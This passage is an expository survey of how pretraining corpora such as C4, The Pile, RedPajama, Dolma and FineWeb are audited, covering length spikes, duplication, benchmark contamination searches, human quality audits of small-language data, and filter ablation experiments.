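Half the files in The Stack have 430 tokens or fewer, but the mean is about 2,800 because a few files are enormous (the longest has 26 million tokens). Four of the corpora include documents containing only spaces and line breaks: 7,533 in The Pile, 3,877 in RedPajama, 1,350 in The Stack and 81 in LAION-2B-en. These are far too few to affect a model, but all of RedPajama's come from its collection of arXiv papers, which suggests that the software converting those papers to text sometimes failed.

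Web addresses identify sources more directly. In mC4-en, google.com supplies over 5 percent of the documents. In LAION-2B-en, an image server of the shopping platform Shopify supplies almost 6 percent of the captions and just over 6 percent of the tokens. The two figures are close because nearly all captions are short. No site dominates C4 by documents or by tokens. Its text comes from 15.7 million sites, half of which contribute fewer than a thousand tokens each.

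RedPajama's figures for sites are almost identical to C4's, with 15.7 million sites and a median of 963 tokens against 964. RedPajama includes a copy of C4, and the match suggests that few of its other documents have a web address. Elazar and colleagues give arxiv.org a share of more than 12 percent in RedPajama, but this is probably its share of the text with addresses, and too high for the corpus as a whole.

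Some analyses count matches to a pattern, and these counts can be badly wrong until someone reads a sample. A search for phone numbers in The Stack, a corpus of code, returned 505 million matches. Elazar and colleagues read 100 of them and found that nine were phone numbers, so they corrected the estimate to 45 million. The same pattern works well on the web pages in C4, where 92 out of 100 matches were phone numbers, but fails on code, which contains many other long numbers.

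### From a length spike to its cause

The distribution of document lengths in a large corpus should be smooth. If 50,000 documents have 3,000 characters, about as many should have 3,001. When one length is much more common than its neighbours, a program usually determined it. To find out which program, an auditor counts the documents at every exact length and reads enough of those at the spike to see what they have in common.

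Nearly 1 percent of the documents in The Pile, around two million, are exactly 8,194 characters long. Elazar and colleagues traced them all to the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, whose text had been truncated to that length. OpenWebText has a spike at 100,000 characters because its builders split every longer document into pieces of that size.

C4's developers had already removed duplicates, and Elazar and colleagues found no two documents with the same text, but the length histogram still had spikes. One group of pages came from a reverse phone lookup site, which printed the same text around a different phone number each time. Phone numbers in one country mostly have the same number of digits, so the pages had the same length without being identical. Another group, probably written to attract search engines, consisted of the same keywords in different orders, so these pages also had the same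 length but different text.

The method depends on the inserted text having a constant length. A template that takes people's names will spread its pages over a dozen or more lengths and may leave no visible spike. Checking lengths can still turn up such pages, as it did in RedPajama with placeholder pages for the alumni of various schools, each with a different name.

A spike also doesn't show that the text is bad. The maths problems were put in The Pile on purpose, while the keyword pages in C4 are web spam that the filters missed, but both look the same in a histogram.

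### Repeated sequences and repeated documents

The most common ten-token sequences are mostly punctuation. In C4, ten question marks in a row occur about 9 million times, ten full stops 7.2 million times and ten dashes 4.4 million times. These figures are upper limits because the counts are hashed. Long runs also inflate them, since a line of 80 dashes contains 71 sequences of ten.

Elazar and colleagues read 100 of the C4 documents that contain the question marks and judged that 68 used them as part of the writer's style, 18 were unintelligible, and 14 had to do with formatting. A filter that treated the question marks as noise and removed all such documents would mostly remove informal writing by people.

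Other common sequences come from website templates. Four of the top ten in C4 are overlapping pieces of a sentence beginning "You can follow any responses to this entry", which blogs print under their posts. Each piece occurs roughly 750,000 times. If each of these pages contains the sentence once, about one C4 document in 500 contains it. In mC4-en, several of the top ten are fragments of Shopify image addresses, each occurring more than 180 million times.

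For whole documents, the usual statistic is the share that has at least one exact copy elsewhere in the corpus. It is easy to misread. The Pile's share is 66 percent, but removing the duplicates would not shrink it by 66 percent, because one copy of each text would stay. The last column below follows from the published counts:

| Corpus | Documents with an exact copy | Average copies of each repeated text | Documents lost if one copy stays |
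|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 66% | 2.1 | 35% |
| LAION-2B-en | 54% | 3.7 | 39% |
| RedPajama | 49% | 2.1 | 26% |
| OSCAR | 38% | 8.3 | 34% |
| S2ORC | 33% | 2.1 | 17% |

In the other five corpora, fewer than 1 percent of documents have an exact copy. The Pile has far more duplication than OSCAR by the first column, but nearly the same amount by the last. The Pile repeats sources that its builders considered good, including Wikipedia up to three times, while OSCAR's duplicates are website boilerplate. OSCAR's most common document, with 1.8 million copies, is a forum notice that visitors must register to log in, and the next, with 990,000, is a notice that JavaScript is disabled. Elazar and colleagues note that many of these texts are automatic replies that blocked the crawler, so the corpus contains the reply instead of the requested page.

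Counts like these have helped developers fix their corpora. While the Allen Institute for AI was building Dolma, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, the toolkit revealed bugs in the first version of the corpus's deduplication code. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final version removed 53.2 percent of web pages for having repeated addresses, then 14.9 percent of the rest for having identical text, or about 60 percent in total. A further step removed 18.7 percent of paragraphs.

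The newer corpora start with even more repetition. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a later model from the same institute, reports that exact copies made up 66 percent of the input documents. Removing them left 12.7 billion documents. The developers then looked for near-duplicates, documents that share most of their short word sequences, and removed nearly a quarter of what remained.

Near-duplicate rates depend heavily on the search settings. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports only 1,729 near-duplicates in a corpus of 159.6 million machine-written documents on science and mathematics, and presents this as confirmation that the text is highly diverse. But the search compared sequences of 60 units, and two documents that follow the same template but differ in a few scattered words may share no sequence that long. Many developers use sequences of five, which would be a much stricter test of diversity.

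### Repetition that survives the removal of duplicates

A corpus without duplicate documents can still contain a lot of repeated text, because different pages share menus, notices and quotations. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent measured this repetition. They removed near-duplicate documents from a corpus, split the remaining documents into lines and, separately, into sentences, and counted how often each line or sentence occurred across the corpus.

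| Occurrences in the corpus | Share of text, by line | Share of text, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2 to 4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 to 20 | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

More than half of the text, counted by sentence, occurs at least twice. The share that repeats exactly is somewhat lower, because the team replaced numbers with placeholders before counting, so "Page 3" and "Page 7" count as the same text.

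Wang and colleagues then read samples from different parts of the distribution. The most frequent pieces were mainly templates, navigation menus, copyright statements and advertisements. Pieces with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and text from successive versions of a page. Among pieces of similar frequency, long ones tended to be complete templates, disclaimers or copied passages, while short ones were often titles and stock phrases that people may have written independently. These descriptions are plausible, but they are impressions from reading, and Wang and colleagues give no percentages for the categories.

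They turned it into a rule for how many copies to keep. For a piece with C copies and a length of L characters, the number is

T = 1 + (g − 1) × a, rounded up, where g = C × 0.97^(C − 1) and a = 1 − L/512, or zero for longer pieces.

A piece of 128 characters with 4 copies keeps 3 of them. With 33 copies it keeps 10, and with 200 copies it keeps only one. Any piece of 512 characters or more keeps one copy, however many there were. (The program spares some further copies so as not to leave documents full of small holes.)

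To test the rule, the team trained a model on each of several versions of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. The original version has 6.28 trillion tokens, and removing near-duplicate documents cut it to 1.01 trillion. That step alone lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 51.9 to 51.5. Also reducing every repeated piece to a single copy raised the score to 52.1, while the new rule removed less text and raised it to 52.9. This supports the idea that some repetition is worth keeping. However, an older method that removes repeated strings separately in each part of the corpus scored 52.8, and a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance.

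### What length says about composition

Different kinds of text have different typical lengths, as the medians for captions and academic papers show. A corpus's make-up therefore depends on the unit of counting. Dolma's published totals give these shares:

| Source | Documents | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 85.5% | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| Reddit posts | 8.6% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Code | 4.8% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
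| Academic papers | 0.9% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Encyclopedias | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Books | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Code has fewer documents than Reddit but more than four times as many tokens. It also makes up a larger share of tokens than of words, because the tokenizer splits it into more tokens per word than other text.

Reddit's low share of tokens partly reflects how much text the developers put in each document. Soldaini and colleagues considered joining all the posts in a discussion into one document, but models performed better when trained on separate posts. The developers also dropped comments of under 500 characters. Both choices shape the length distribution of this part of Dolma, so it does not reliably show how much people write in a Reddit post or comment.

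The problem is more serious in the German Commons, a collection of openly licensed German text with 35.8 million documents and 154.6 billion tokens. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, sort it into seven domains. The "cultural" domain consists largely of books, but its length profile rises steeply below 1,000 tokens, as it would for short web pages. They explain that some of its sources had split books into pages.

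The totals for each source show how this happened. The corpus stores the Berlin State Library's collection of about 25,000 literary works as 2.6 million page scans, which average about 140 tokens each. If the pages were joined, the works would average over 14,000 tokens. Another 3.1 million cultural documents are transcripts of speech, averaging about 1,000 tokens each. These two sources make up 94 percent of the domain's documents. A third source, of public-domain books and periodicals, has about 120,000 documents, but they average around 400,000 tokens each and contain nine tenths of the domain's text.

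Cultural text therefore includes both the shortest and the longest documents in the corpus. It accounts for 84 percent of all tokens in documents of more than 32,768 tokens. The domain's mean document length, about 8,900 tokens, isn't typical of any of its main sources. Gienapp and colleagues didn't treat all books alike, since they joined the pages of a British Library collection that had also arrived in pieces. Comparing the two libraries by document length would therefore show a huge difference unrelated to the books' contents.

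### Searching for test questions

Benchmark contamination is too rare to show up in a profile, so Elazar and colleagues searched for the test questions themselves.

To measure benchmark contamination, Elazar and colleagues searched C4, OSCAR, The Pile and RedPajama for test items from 82 datasets. They chose these from the 279 datasets covered by the PromptSource repository, keeping those that they could download automatically and that had a test set and at least two input fields. A typical test item is a pair of sentences, where the model has to decide whether the first implies the second. One of the sentences could easily appear on the web by coincidence, but both are unlikely to appear in one document unless it copies the benchmark. The researchers therefore counted a test item as contaminated if all of its input fields occurred in a single document.

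For 15 of the 82 datasets, at least 5 percent of the test items were in at least one corpus. RedPajama was the worst affected, with every test item of COPA, a benchmark on causes and effects, while the other three corpora contained about 1 percent. It also had 67 percent of the items in RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, and the others had no more than 0.2 percent. The remaining 67 datasets each had under 5 percent of their test items in any one corpus, though Elazar and colleagues describe them as absent. Some, such as WinoGrande, had no test items in any corpus, but RedPajama contained 4.3 percent of those in XSum, a set of news articles and summaries.

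These percentages are upper bounds on exact matches, for two reasons. The fields could be in any order and any distance apart, so a long document might contain both by accident. The search also left out the answers, because different copies of a benchmark write them differently ("entailment" in one, "0" in another), so a match may be a page with the question and no answer. LIAR, which has a high rate of 45 percent in RedPajama, is a collection of politicians' statements that could well appear in ordinary news reports. The percentages are not upper bounds on contamination in general, because the search can miss a test item if even one word has been changed.

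### Newer searches

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, extended the search to 46 terabytes. Their index takes up only 44 percent as much space as the text, where earlier ones took up at least twice as much, and building it took 50 days on one machine. They searched for up to 1,000 items from each of 24 benchmarks. The program cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at every word, and looked up each string. If at least 80 percent of the strings were in the corpus, the item counted as "dirty". The table gives the percentage of dirty items in The Pile, in the 17-terabyte web corpus DCLM-baseline and in two monthly crawls by Common Crawl:

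| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (maths competition) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

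AIME 2024 could not have been in The Pile, which dates from 2020. AIME's 10 percent rate in the January crawl represents three problems out of 30. SQuAD's rates in two consecutive months were 2.7 and 33 percent, so the rate in one crawl is a poor guide to the rate in the next. SQuAD's rates are also less alarming than they look, because for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia.

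The matches for the other benchmarks are more worrying. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, 83 percent appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 11 percent appeared without an answer, and only 1 percent were false positives, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated dialogue. In the January crawl, 58 percent appeared with the correct answer in that format and 30 percent appeared without an answer.

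A different search of DCLM text gave nearly opposite results. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search for 13-word sequences from 303,139 items in 12 benchmarks. In samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora, nine of the benchmarks had matches for under 0.3 percent of their items. The search flagged 80 items from HellaSwag, where Xu and colleagues found none, and eight from ARC-Easy, where they found 32 percent. The HellaSwag difference may arise because a single shared 13-word sequence is easier to find than an 80 percent overlap. The ARC-Easy difference is probably due to sample size. If a question occurs once in a billion documents, a sample of a million has a one in a thousand chance of including it.

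Developers now often search their own data for benchmark text, and they tend to report tiny rates. *FLUX* reports benchmark text in 243 of about 62 million documents and calls this negligible. QVAC Genesis III had 17 such documents in 159.6 million. Its developers also read 190 apparent matches with SQuAD and rejected all of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports searching all the training data of a family of open models for matching eight-token sequences. Of the 37 datasets with any match, 35 had a rate of 0.01 percent or lower.

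But the share of documents containing test questions doesn't show how much a benchmark is harmed. The 243 documents in FLUX matched 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. That could be around 2 percent of MMLU's test set, which has about 14,000 questions, and it is several thousand times the share of documents. In a dataset of a billion documents, 0.01 percent would be 100,000 documents, enough to hold every question in most benchmarks. All three teams were searching to clean their data, so their figures count only what they found. The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

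Exact search may miss many matches even when nobody has deliberately reworded the text. *BenchMarker* (2026) compares an ordinary web search with an exact search of common training corpora, run with an earlier version of Infini-gram, as ways to find out whether a multiple-choice question is online. The exact search was significantly less accurate. Part of the gap may be due to questions that are online but not in those corpora. For an audit of the corpora, finding no match for these questions would be the correct result.

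Searching only the web text can also miss the worst cases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) is mainly about reworded test items, but it also reports that a reinforcement learning dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Olmo team, which developed the dataset, had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

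## How well the measurements agree with human readers

A rule can pick out unusual documents, but someone has to read them to find out whether they are bad. Most C4 documents with ten question marks in a row turned out to be informal writing by people, and most of the strings flagged as phone numbers in The Stack were other numbers.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 documents in a corpus are spam. A rule based on word length flags 40 documents, and 30 of those are spam. The rule's precision, the share of flagged documents that are spam, is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Its recall, the share of spam documents that it flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent.

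An auditor can estimate a rule's precision by reading a few dozen of the documents it flags. Estimating recall also requires finding the defective documents it missed among the unflagged ones. If one document in a thousand is defective, an auditor has to read about 50,000 random documents to find 50 examples. Most audits therefore report only precision, but a rule with excellent precision may still miss most of the defective documents.

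Penedo and colleagues measured both for a filter meant to clean up text in small languages. Language identification is much less reliable for these languages than its test scores suggest. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 percent of the pages in a small language and mislabels one in a thousand other pages as being in that language. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 99.9 percent. If one web page in 10,000 is in the language, then among ten million pages the classifier finds 900 of the 1,000 real ones and adds about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 8 percent.

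The filter keeps a document only if it contains at least one word that is common in the language and rare elsewhere, or if its web address hints at the language. For each of three languages, native speakers checked 2,000 random documents labelled as that language. Of those labelled as Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, only 42 were in Gilaki. The filter kept 147 documents, including 40 of the 42, so precision (the share of documents that were in Gilaki) rose from 2 to 27 percent, and recall (the share of Gilaki documents kept) was 95 percent. For Bavarian, precision rose from 69 to 95 percent, but for Moroccan Arabic it rose only from 1.8 to 4.1 percent. The finished corpus has 2.4 million documents labelled Moroccan Arabic. If the 4.1 percent holds for them, only about 100,000 are in Moroccan Arabic.

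### The audit of 205 corpora

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited 205 corpora from five datasets widely used at the time. OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary web text, while CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain sentence pairs for training translation systems. Fifty-one volunteers read 100 random lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer than 100. They labelled each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for sentence pairs, wrongly translated. Within the correct lines, they marked short phrases and boilerplate separately.

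Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines, and 87 were less than half correct. These figures overstate quality, because the volunteers were told to forgive small errors. Many of them didn't speak the language they were judging and relied on dictionaries and web searches. Kreutzer and colleagues compared such labels with those of proficient speakers on part of CCAligned. The labels agreed 79 percent of the time on whether a pair was correct.

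Developers could easily overlook the problem because it was concentrated in small languages. In mC4, 72 percent of sentences were correct when every language had equal weight, but 93 percent were correct when every sentence had equal weight. A random sample of mC4 sentences would have come mostly from English, Russian, Spanish and a few other large languages, whose text was nearly perfect.

The audit also recorded the average length of the lines that the volunteers read, so length can be tested as a sign of quality. In CCAligned, 27 of the 65 audited corpora had under 20 percent correct pairs. A rule that flags corpora with an average under 20 characters would pick out seven, all among the 27, giving 100 percent precision and 26 percent recall. Raising the cut-off to 30 characters would flag 14 corpora, 13 of them among the 27. The exception is Chinese as written in Taiwan, which uses fewer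 characters to say the same thing. Recall would still be only 48 percent, and even that overstates how well the rule works, since both cut-offs were chosen with the audit results already known.

The other bad corpora mostly had unremarkable lengths. The Swedish lines averaged 104 characters and were 97 percent correct, while the Shona lines averaged 103 and were 5 percent correct. Most of the Shona pairs were in the right languages but weren't translations of each other, which a length count can't detect. Length also missed worse cases, such as an Azerbaijani corpus whose lines averaged 116 characters, where 58 percent of the pairs contained something that wasn't language.

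When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger language-identification classifier over the noisy CCAligned corpora, median precision rose from 14 to 44 percent, but recall fell by 77.5 percent. For a language with a few thousand good sentences, that may leave too little to train on.

### Boilerplate in the right language

Newer datasets still have these problems, at least for small languages. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the same labels to Lombard, which has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. One native speaker read 100 examples from each corpus:

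| Corpus | Lombard examples | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong language, wrong translation or not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (pairs with English) | 8.7 million | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1.6 million | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,000 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The share of text judged correct can depend heavily on how boilerplate is classified. Kreutzer and colleagues counted it as correct in their headline figures, and by that standard the CulturaX sample is 100 percent correct. Signoroni and Rychlý counted it as unusable, which reduces the correct share to 7 percent. The boilerplate consists almost entirely of short Wikipedia articles about towns and stations, which bots generated from templates.

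These articles can also distort a count of dialects. A classifier assigned 98 percent of the CulturaX sample to Eastern Lombard spellings, which are rare in the other corpora. A reader can see that the sample is mostly one template with different place names, but from the numbers alone, CulturaX would look like a valuable source of Eastern Lombard.

Bots have written much of Wikipedia in other languages too. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran every non-English edition through filters normally used on web text. They stripped out characters from the wrong script, then removed identical and nearly identical articles. The filters removed 29 percent of articles but only 12 percent of characters, because the repeated articles tend to be short. In the Yorùbá edition, removing identical articles alone cut almost 60 percent of the total, and many of those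 removed consisted of a single word meaning "Reference".

Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived, then compared five simple measurements across the tiers: length in words, number of distinct words, entropy, words per line and the share of lines ending in punctuation. All five declined steadily from the first tier to the third. In the fourth tier, which lost the most text, three of the five broke the pattern. Bots wrote about 99 percent of the Cebuano edition, which scored high on punctuation because its templates contain well-formed sentences. Its low entropy was a better clue to the bot-written text, which repeats the same words.

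But the tiers come from automatic filters, so this comparison mainly shows that some measurements agree with others. Tatariya and colleagues considered it unfeasible to get native-speaker judgements for more than 340 languages. Instead, they trained small models, and those trained on the filtered text mostly did about as well as those trained on all of it. That suggests the removed articles were of little use for training, but it doesn't show that a Yorùbá or Cebuano reader would call them bad.

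### The audit of Slovak FineWeb2

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) combined counts with reading to search the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. They used an agent, a language model that can use tools, to do the searching. It could query every document's metadata without limit, including the web address, crawl date, language score and number of near-duplicates, but it could read only up to 300 documents per run. Its instructions named no particular defect to look for. For each problem it found, the agent had to write a rule that a program could apply to the whole corpus.

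Three runs produced seven different rules. A native speaker then judged documents that the rules had selected, mixed with randomly chosen documents as a control. The speaker did not see the web addresses or know why each document was included. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly in Slovak or was junk, such as a keyword list or incoherent machine-written text.

| What the rule selects | Share of documents | Defective / judged |
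|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free web hosting | 5.32% | 14 / 19 |
| Adult spam, first rule | 0.39% | 16 / 19 |
| Adult spam, second rule | 0.36% | 10 / 12 |
| Adult spam, third rule | 0.20% | 20 / 20 |
| Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 / 21 |
| The same, without the content farm | 0.12% | 9 / 17 |
| Sites whose address starts with "slo." | 0.28% | 1 / 14 |
| Random control | – | 2 / 25 |

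Six of the seven rules did much better than chance, but the samples are small, so the true rates are uncertain. For the content farm, the 95 percent interval runs from 51 to 88 percent. The two Czech rules also overlap, because the second is the first with the content farm excluded. The second rule's defect rate is much lower, so some of the first rule's success may come from farm pages that happened to contain Czech.

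The content farm, by far the largest finding, consists of 1.4 million pages on 2,851 subdomains of a free Google hosting service. The pages are stitched together from fragments about finance, news and other topics. They average 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, so the farm holds 12.3 percent of all running words, and counting only documents would underestimate its effect on a model by more than half.

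FineWeb2's filters let the farm through because its pages score well on the usual measurements. Their average language score is 0.98 out of 1, and almost none has a near-duplicate. Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter settings, requiring a score of at least 0.9, no more than two near-identical copies and agreement among three other language identifiers. These settings kept 86.6 percent of the farm's pages but only 52 percent of the other documents, so they would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3 to about 8.6 percent.

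The annotator found only one of 14 documents from addresses starting with "slo." defective, about the same rate as in the control, so the labels didn't support the rule for these sites. The agent had described the sites as a network of health and lifestyle articles machine-translated from Russian, partly because the addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters. The agent could still be right about where the text came from, because the annotator couldn't see the addresses and the guidelines counted a decent translation as good text. The annotator also gave 12 of the 14 labels before Šuppa and colleagues clarified that fluent pages written only to place links or keywords are junk, but later reviewed those labels and kept them. The pages may be fine for someone who wants readable Slovak, though perhaps not for someone who wants text written by Slovaks. Deleting them would remove 3.2 percent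 of the corpus's words.

To check whether the agent was worth using, Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model four samples of 300 documents each, without any tools. The model saw the metadata and first 400 characters of every document. One sample was random, and the others were chosen for the lowest language scores, disagreement between language identifiers, or the most near-duplicates. A rule counted as validated if at least five of its documents had labels and at least half of those were defective. The low-score sample led to four validated rules and cost $1.03. The three agent runs produced two, three and three validated rules, and cost $2.21 to $2.84 each. Even the random sample was enough to discover the content farm, because 300 random documents contain about 16 of its pages.

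The agent measured each problem across the whole corpus, which the simple samples could not do. Applying all seven of its rules to the corpus takes 0.7 seconds, while having a language model classify every document would cost at least $12,000. But the defect rates all estimate precision. Together the rules select 6.1 percent of the documents, and a control sample with two defective documents is much too small to estimate how many defective documents the rules miss.

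### Small languages with clean profiles

Sometimes a crude count is enough to reveal a problem. While building FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues noticed that Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online, had two terabytes of text after filtering. By comparison, the finished corpus has 1.5 terabytes of German. They read the Dagbani text and found that most of it was English and German.

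The failure came from a faulty list of frequent words. One filter required each document to contain at least two of the language's most common words, which the team had taken from the Dagbani Wikipedia. Many articles there were untranslated copies from the English edition, so the list included common English words and English pages passed the filter. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the same filter removed over 99 percent of the supposed Dagbani text.

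Penedo and colleagues inspected corpora in more than 500 languages by hand and found many small ones made up almost entirely of Bible passages or Wikipedia articles. They then counted web addresses for all 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, about 70 percent, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

A corpus that consists mostly of a Bible translation can look clean in every length and frequency profile. The translation is carefully edited prose, so its words have normal lengths for the language and its lines end in punctuation. Its chapters are long enough to pass a minimum length, and its most common words are the same small grammatical words as in a newspaper. The frequencies of the remaining words can fall much as Zipf's law predicts. Words like "Lord" and "prophet" will be unusually common, but an auditor can only tell by comparing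 the corpus with other writing in the language, and there may be almost no such writing online.

Comparing the corpus with a trusted reference doesn't help if both are the same kind of text. FineWeb2 takes several of its cut-offs from each language's Wikipedia. Where there is no Wikipedia, it uses the text that trained its language classifier, and for many small languages the only clean text available for this is the Bible. A corpus of Bible chapters will match that reference very well. A person can spot the problem from the web addresses, or from a few minutes of reading if they know the language.

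## Training experiments that test cut-offs on simple measurements

Readers can judge whether the documents that a filter removes are bad, but not whether removing them improves a model. A page of disclaimers, for example, may be dull to read but harmless as training data. Developers test a filter's effect with ablation runs, in which they train small models to measure the effect of one change in the data. They train one model on a corpus with a filtering rule applied and another on the same corpus without that rule, then compare the models' scores on a set of benchmarks. The models have the same design and train on the same number of tokens, so any difference in scores should come from the rule or from chance.

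*The FineWeb Datasets* describes more than 70 models trained to compare versions of the corpus, each with 1.71 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In most tests of filters, each model trained on about 28 billion tokens, a tiny part of the corpus. FineWeb's developers trained two models on every version, with different random samples of the text and different starting values, and averaged their scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school knowledge. Scores on these benchmarks varied little between samples, rose steadily during training and were above chance even for models this small.

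### The Gopher and C4 rules

Most of the rules that developers test in this way come from two older projects. DeepMind published one set in 2021 with its language model Gopher. These rules remove whole documents, and the likely target of each is fairly easy to guess:

| Remove the document if | Likely target |
|---|---|
| it has under 50 or over 100,000 words | Error pages and stubs; data dumps |
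| its mean word length is under 3 or over 10 characters | Spaced-out letters and tables of figures; web addresses and text with missing spaces |
| it has more than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | Hashtag lists, truncated previews |
| over 90% of its lines start with a bullet point | Menus and lists of links |
| over 30% of its lines end with an ellipsis | Index pages that show the start of each article |
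| under 80% of its words contain a letter | Price lists, scores, timetables |
| it has fewer than two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with" | Keyword lists, code, other languages |

The limits on word length are loose for English. Mendenhall's samples from *Vanity Fair* averaged 4.5 letters per word, and ordinary prose rarely comes near the limits of 3 and 10. A page that puts a space after every letter has a mean of 1, and a page of web addresses might have a mean of 40. The rule therefore catches text that isn't prose, but it passes a casino advertisement because the words have normal lengths.

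A second group of Gopher rules measures repetition within a document. They limit the share of duplicate lines, the share of characters in the most common sequence of two, three or four words, and the share in repeated sequences of five to ten words. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *RedPajama* that repetitive pages tend to be uninformative. Language models are also prone to repeating phrases, and cleaner training text might reduce this.

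The other set of rules comes from C4. Many of these rules act on single lines, deleting any that do not end in a punctuation mark or that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy. Others drop whole pages that are very short, contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or contain a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose.

FineWeb's developers tested the C4 rules on the 2019 crawl that C4 came from, after applying the Gopher rules and removing duplicates. They looked mainly at HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark on which models trained on C4 still outscored theirs. Applying all the C4 rules closed the gap. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule, but it deleted about 30 percent of all tokens. The other rules together removed only about 7 percent and improved results more than the punctuation rule alone, so FineWeb's developers adopted all the rules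 except that one.

The rule labelled "word lengths" in this test most likely refers to length counted in words, because C4's rules set a minimum number of words per line and of sentences per page but, unlike Gopher's, don't limit mean word length. The rule removed 4.3 percent of tokens for a small gain, but this is not evidence about how long words should be.

### Choosing cut-offs from histograms

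Earlier developers had mostly written rules after looking at bad pages. FineWeb's developers wanted a more systematic method. It required two similar bodies of text, one better than the other, and they got these from a failed experiment.

The developers tried removing duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, starting with the newest. By the time the program reached the oldest crawls, it was deleting up to 90 percent of the text, because later crawls contained the same pages. About 31 billion tokens remained from one 2013 crawl. A model trained on this remainder did worse than one trained on 171 billion tokens recovered from the deleted part. When the developers read samples, they found that the remainder had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text. Presumably a page that stays online for years is better, on average, than one that soon disappears.

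This gave them a worse version of the 2013 crawl (with duplicates removed across all crawls) and a better version (with duplicates removed only within that crawl). They computed more than 50 statistics for the documents in each, including line count, mean line and word length, and several measures of repetition. Where the two distributions differed clearly, they compared the histograms and placed a cut-off around the region where the worse version had more documents. For example, documents in which under 12 percent of lines end in punctuation were much more common in the worse version, so 12 percent became a candidate cut-off.

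The comparison produced 16 candidate filters. FineWeb's developers tested each with 28-billion-token runs on the 2019 crawl, so the text they used to choose the cut-offs was not the text they used to test them. Nine of the 16 results show the pattern:

| Remove documents with | Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12% of lines ending in punctuation | 10.14% | 42.85 |
| Many characters in duplicated lines | 12.47% | 42.78 |
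| Over 67% of lines shorter than 30 characters | 3.37% | 42.65 |
| Over 50% of lines shorter than 30 characters | 11.17% | 42.53 |
| Under 7 words per line on average | 2.32% | 42.56 |
| A large share of text in the most common short phrases | 56.71% | 42.58 |
| Mean line length under 56 characters | 6.48% | 42.12 |
| The same, removing only half of them | 3.24% | 42.93 |
| Mean line length under 40 characters, removing only half | 1.50% | 42.03 |

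*The FineWeb Datasets* kept the first three filters, which together removed about 22 percent of tokens and raised the average score by about one point. Longer runs of 350 billion tokens confirmed that each stage of the pipeline, including this filtering stage, improved the models. The paper's main text gives the cut-off for duplicated lines as 10 percent of characters, but its appendix gives 1 percent, which matters to anyone reproducing the corpus.

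None of the 16 candidates uses word length, although mean word length was among the statistics. This doesn't show that word length is uninformative, because the Gopher rules had already removed every document with a mean outside 3 to 10 characters, and the better and worse versions may have had similar word lengths within that range.

The scores of single filters are less convincing than the combined result. All 16 lie within 0.9 points of one another. The highest came from removing half of the documents whose lines average under 56 characters, a filter that FineWeb's developers did not keep. Removing all of these documents scored 0.8 points lower. Chance is a likelier explanation for at least part of this pattern than the idea that keeping half preserves valuable documents, such as poems and dialogue, because removing half with a cut-off of 40 characters produced the lowest score of all.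 If chance can move a score by half a point, the ranking of most of these filters means little.

### Adapting cut-offs to other languages

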